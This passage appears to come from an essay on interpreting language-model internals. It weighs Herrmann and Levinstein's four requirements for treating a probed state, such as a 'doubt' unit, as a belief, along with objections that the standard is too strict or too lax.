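*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) discusses probes that other researchers had trained to tell from a model's activations whether a sentence was true. Their sentences included "Penguins can fly" but no negations such as "Penguins cannot fly". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negations to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had probably detected something other than truth that correlated with it in the original sentences, though the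 model might instead have been confused about negation.

They propose four requirements for treating a state as something like a belief. The state should be accurate on questions the model should be able to answer, coherent when someone rephrases or combines sentences, and uniform across subjects, and the model should use it to produce its output. All four apply to the doubt variable. It should be right about obvious cases, respond similarly to "I doubt it" and "I'm not convinced", lie in the same direction for doubts about letters and doubts about the weather, and affect what the model does next.

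None of the four requirements is enough alone. Many properties, such as being easy to check online, coincide with truth on any set of sentences with agreed answers, and many of these properties are also coherent. The accuracy requirement is limited to questions the model should get right, so it allows the model to be wrong about others. Herrmann and Levinstein hope that researchers who can reliably read a model's true beliefs could then use the same method to find its false ones.

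### Objections to the realist standard

A common complaint is that these requirements are too strict for features that people find useful. A manager might use the doubt unit to decide which customers' emails need a phone call. If the unit picks out the right emails, she doesn't need to care whether the network has a concept of doubt, because she is relying on a prediction that she can check against her own customers. She would need the stronger claim if she told a customer "our system detected that you were unsure", or if she expected the unit to keep working after a new email template removed the word "perhaps".

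Borsboom treats validity as all or nothing, but Herrmann and Levinstein think a state can meet their requirements to varying degrees, and that calling it a belief becomes more helpful the better it meets them. This seems a sensible way to talk about representations that are still crude, though it doesn't make what caused a reading a matter of degree.

The opposite complaint, that the standard is too lax, is harder to answer. Larroulet Philippi objects that any causal influence would count, which is especially serious for neural networks because everything in them depends on the text. If doubt adds 1 to the activations along its own direction, it typically changes them by about 0.02 along a random direction. Taken literally, Borsboom's definition would make thousands of units valid measures of doubt, and of nearly everything else that texts express.

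Researchers can respond by comparing the size of the influence with that of others. In the crossed example, hedging words affected the unit five times as much as doubt did, so nobody should use the unit to tell doubt from hedging. Researchers can also require the influence to run through a state that the network uses for questions about doubt. This requirement excludes most random directions, but it adds to Borsboom's definition, and someone still has to decide how much influence is enough for a given purpose.

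The causal condition may be impossible to test for concepts that have no name. To test whether changing an attribute changes the reading, a researcher must be able to recognise the attribute without relying on the reading. People can do this for doubt, but if they can't recognise the property that a unit responds to, they can identify it only through the unit and describe it only as "whatever activates it". Asking a language model for help may just hide the problem. Chalmers questions researchers' use of Claude's own judgements about texts and pictures to interpret Claude's features.

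A researcher can run some checks without knowing the right answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a coherent set of beliefs must still imply that it is one or the other. A researcher could check whether an unnamed state stays the same when she rewords a passage, whether separately trained networks have states that agree about new passages, and whether later layers use the state. Good results would be evidence that the network has a variable of some kind, but they wouldn't show what the variable represents. Until she has another way to detect what it represents, she can't tell a correct reading from a mistake.
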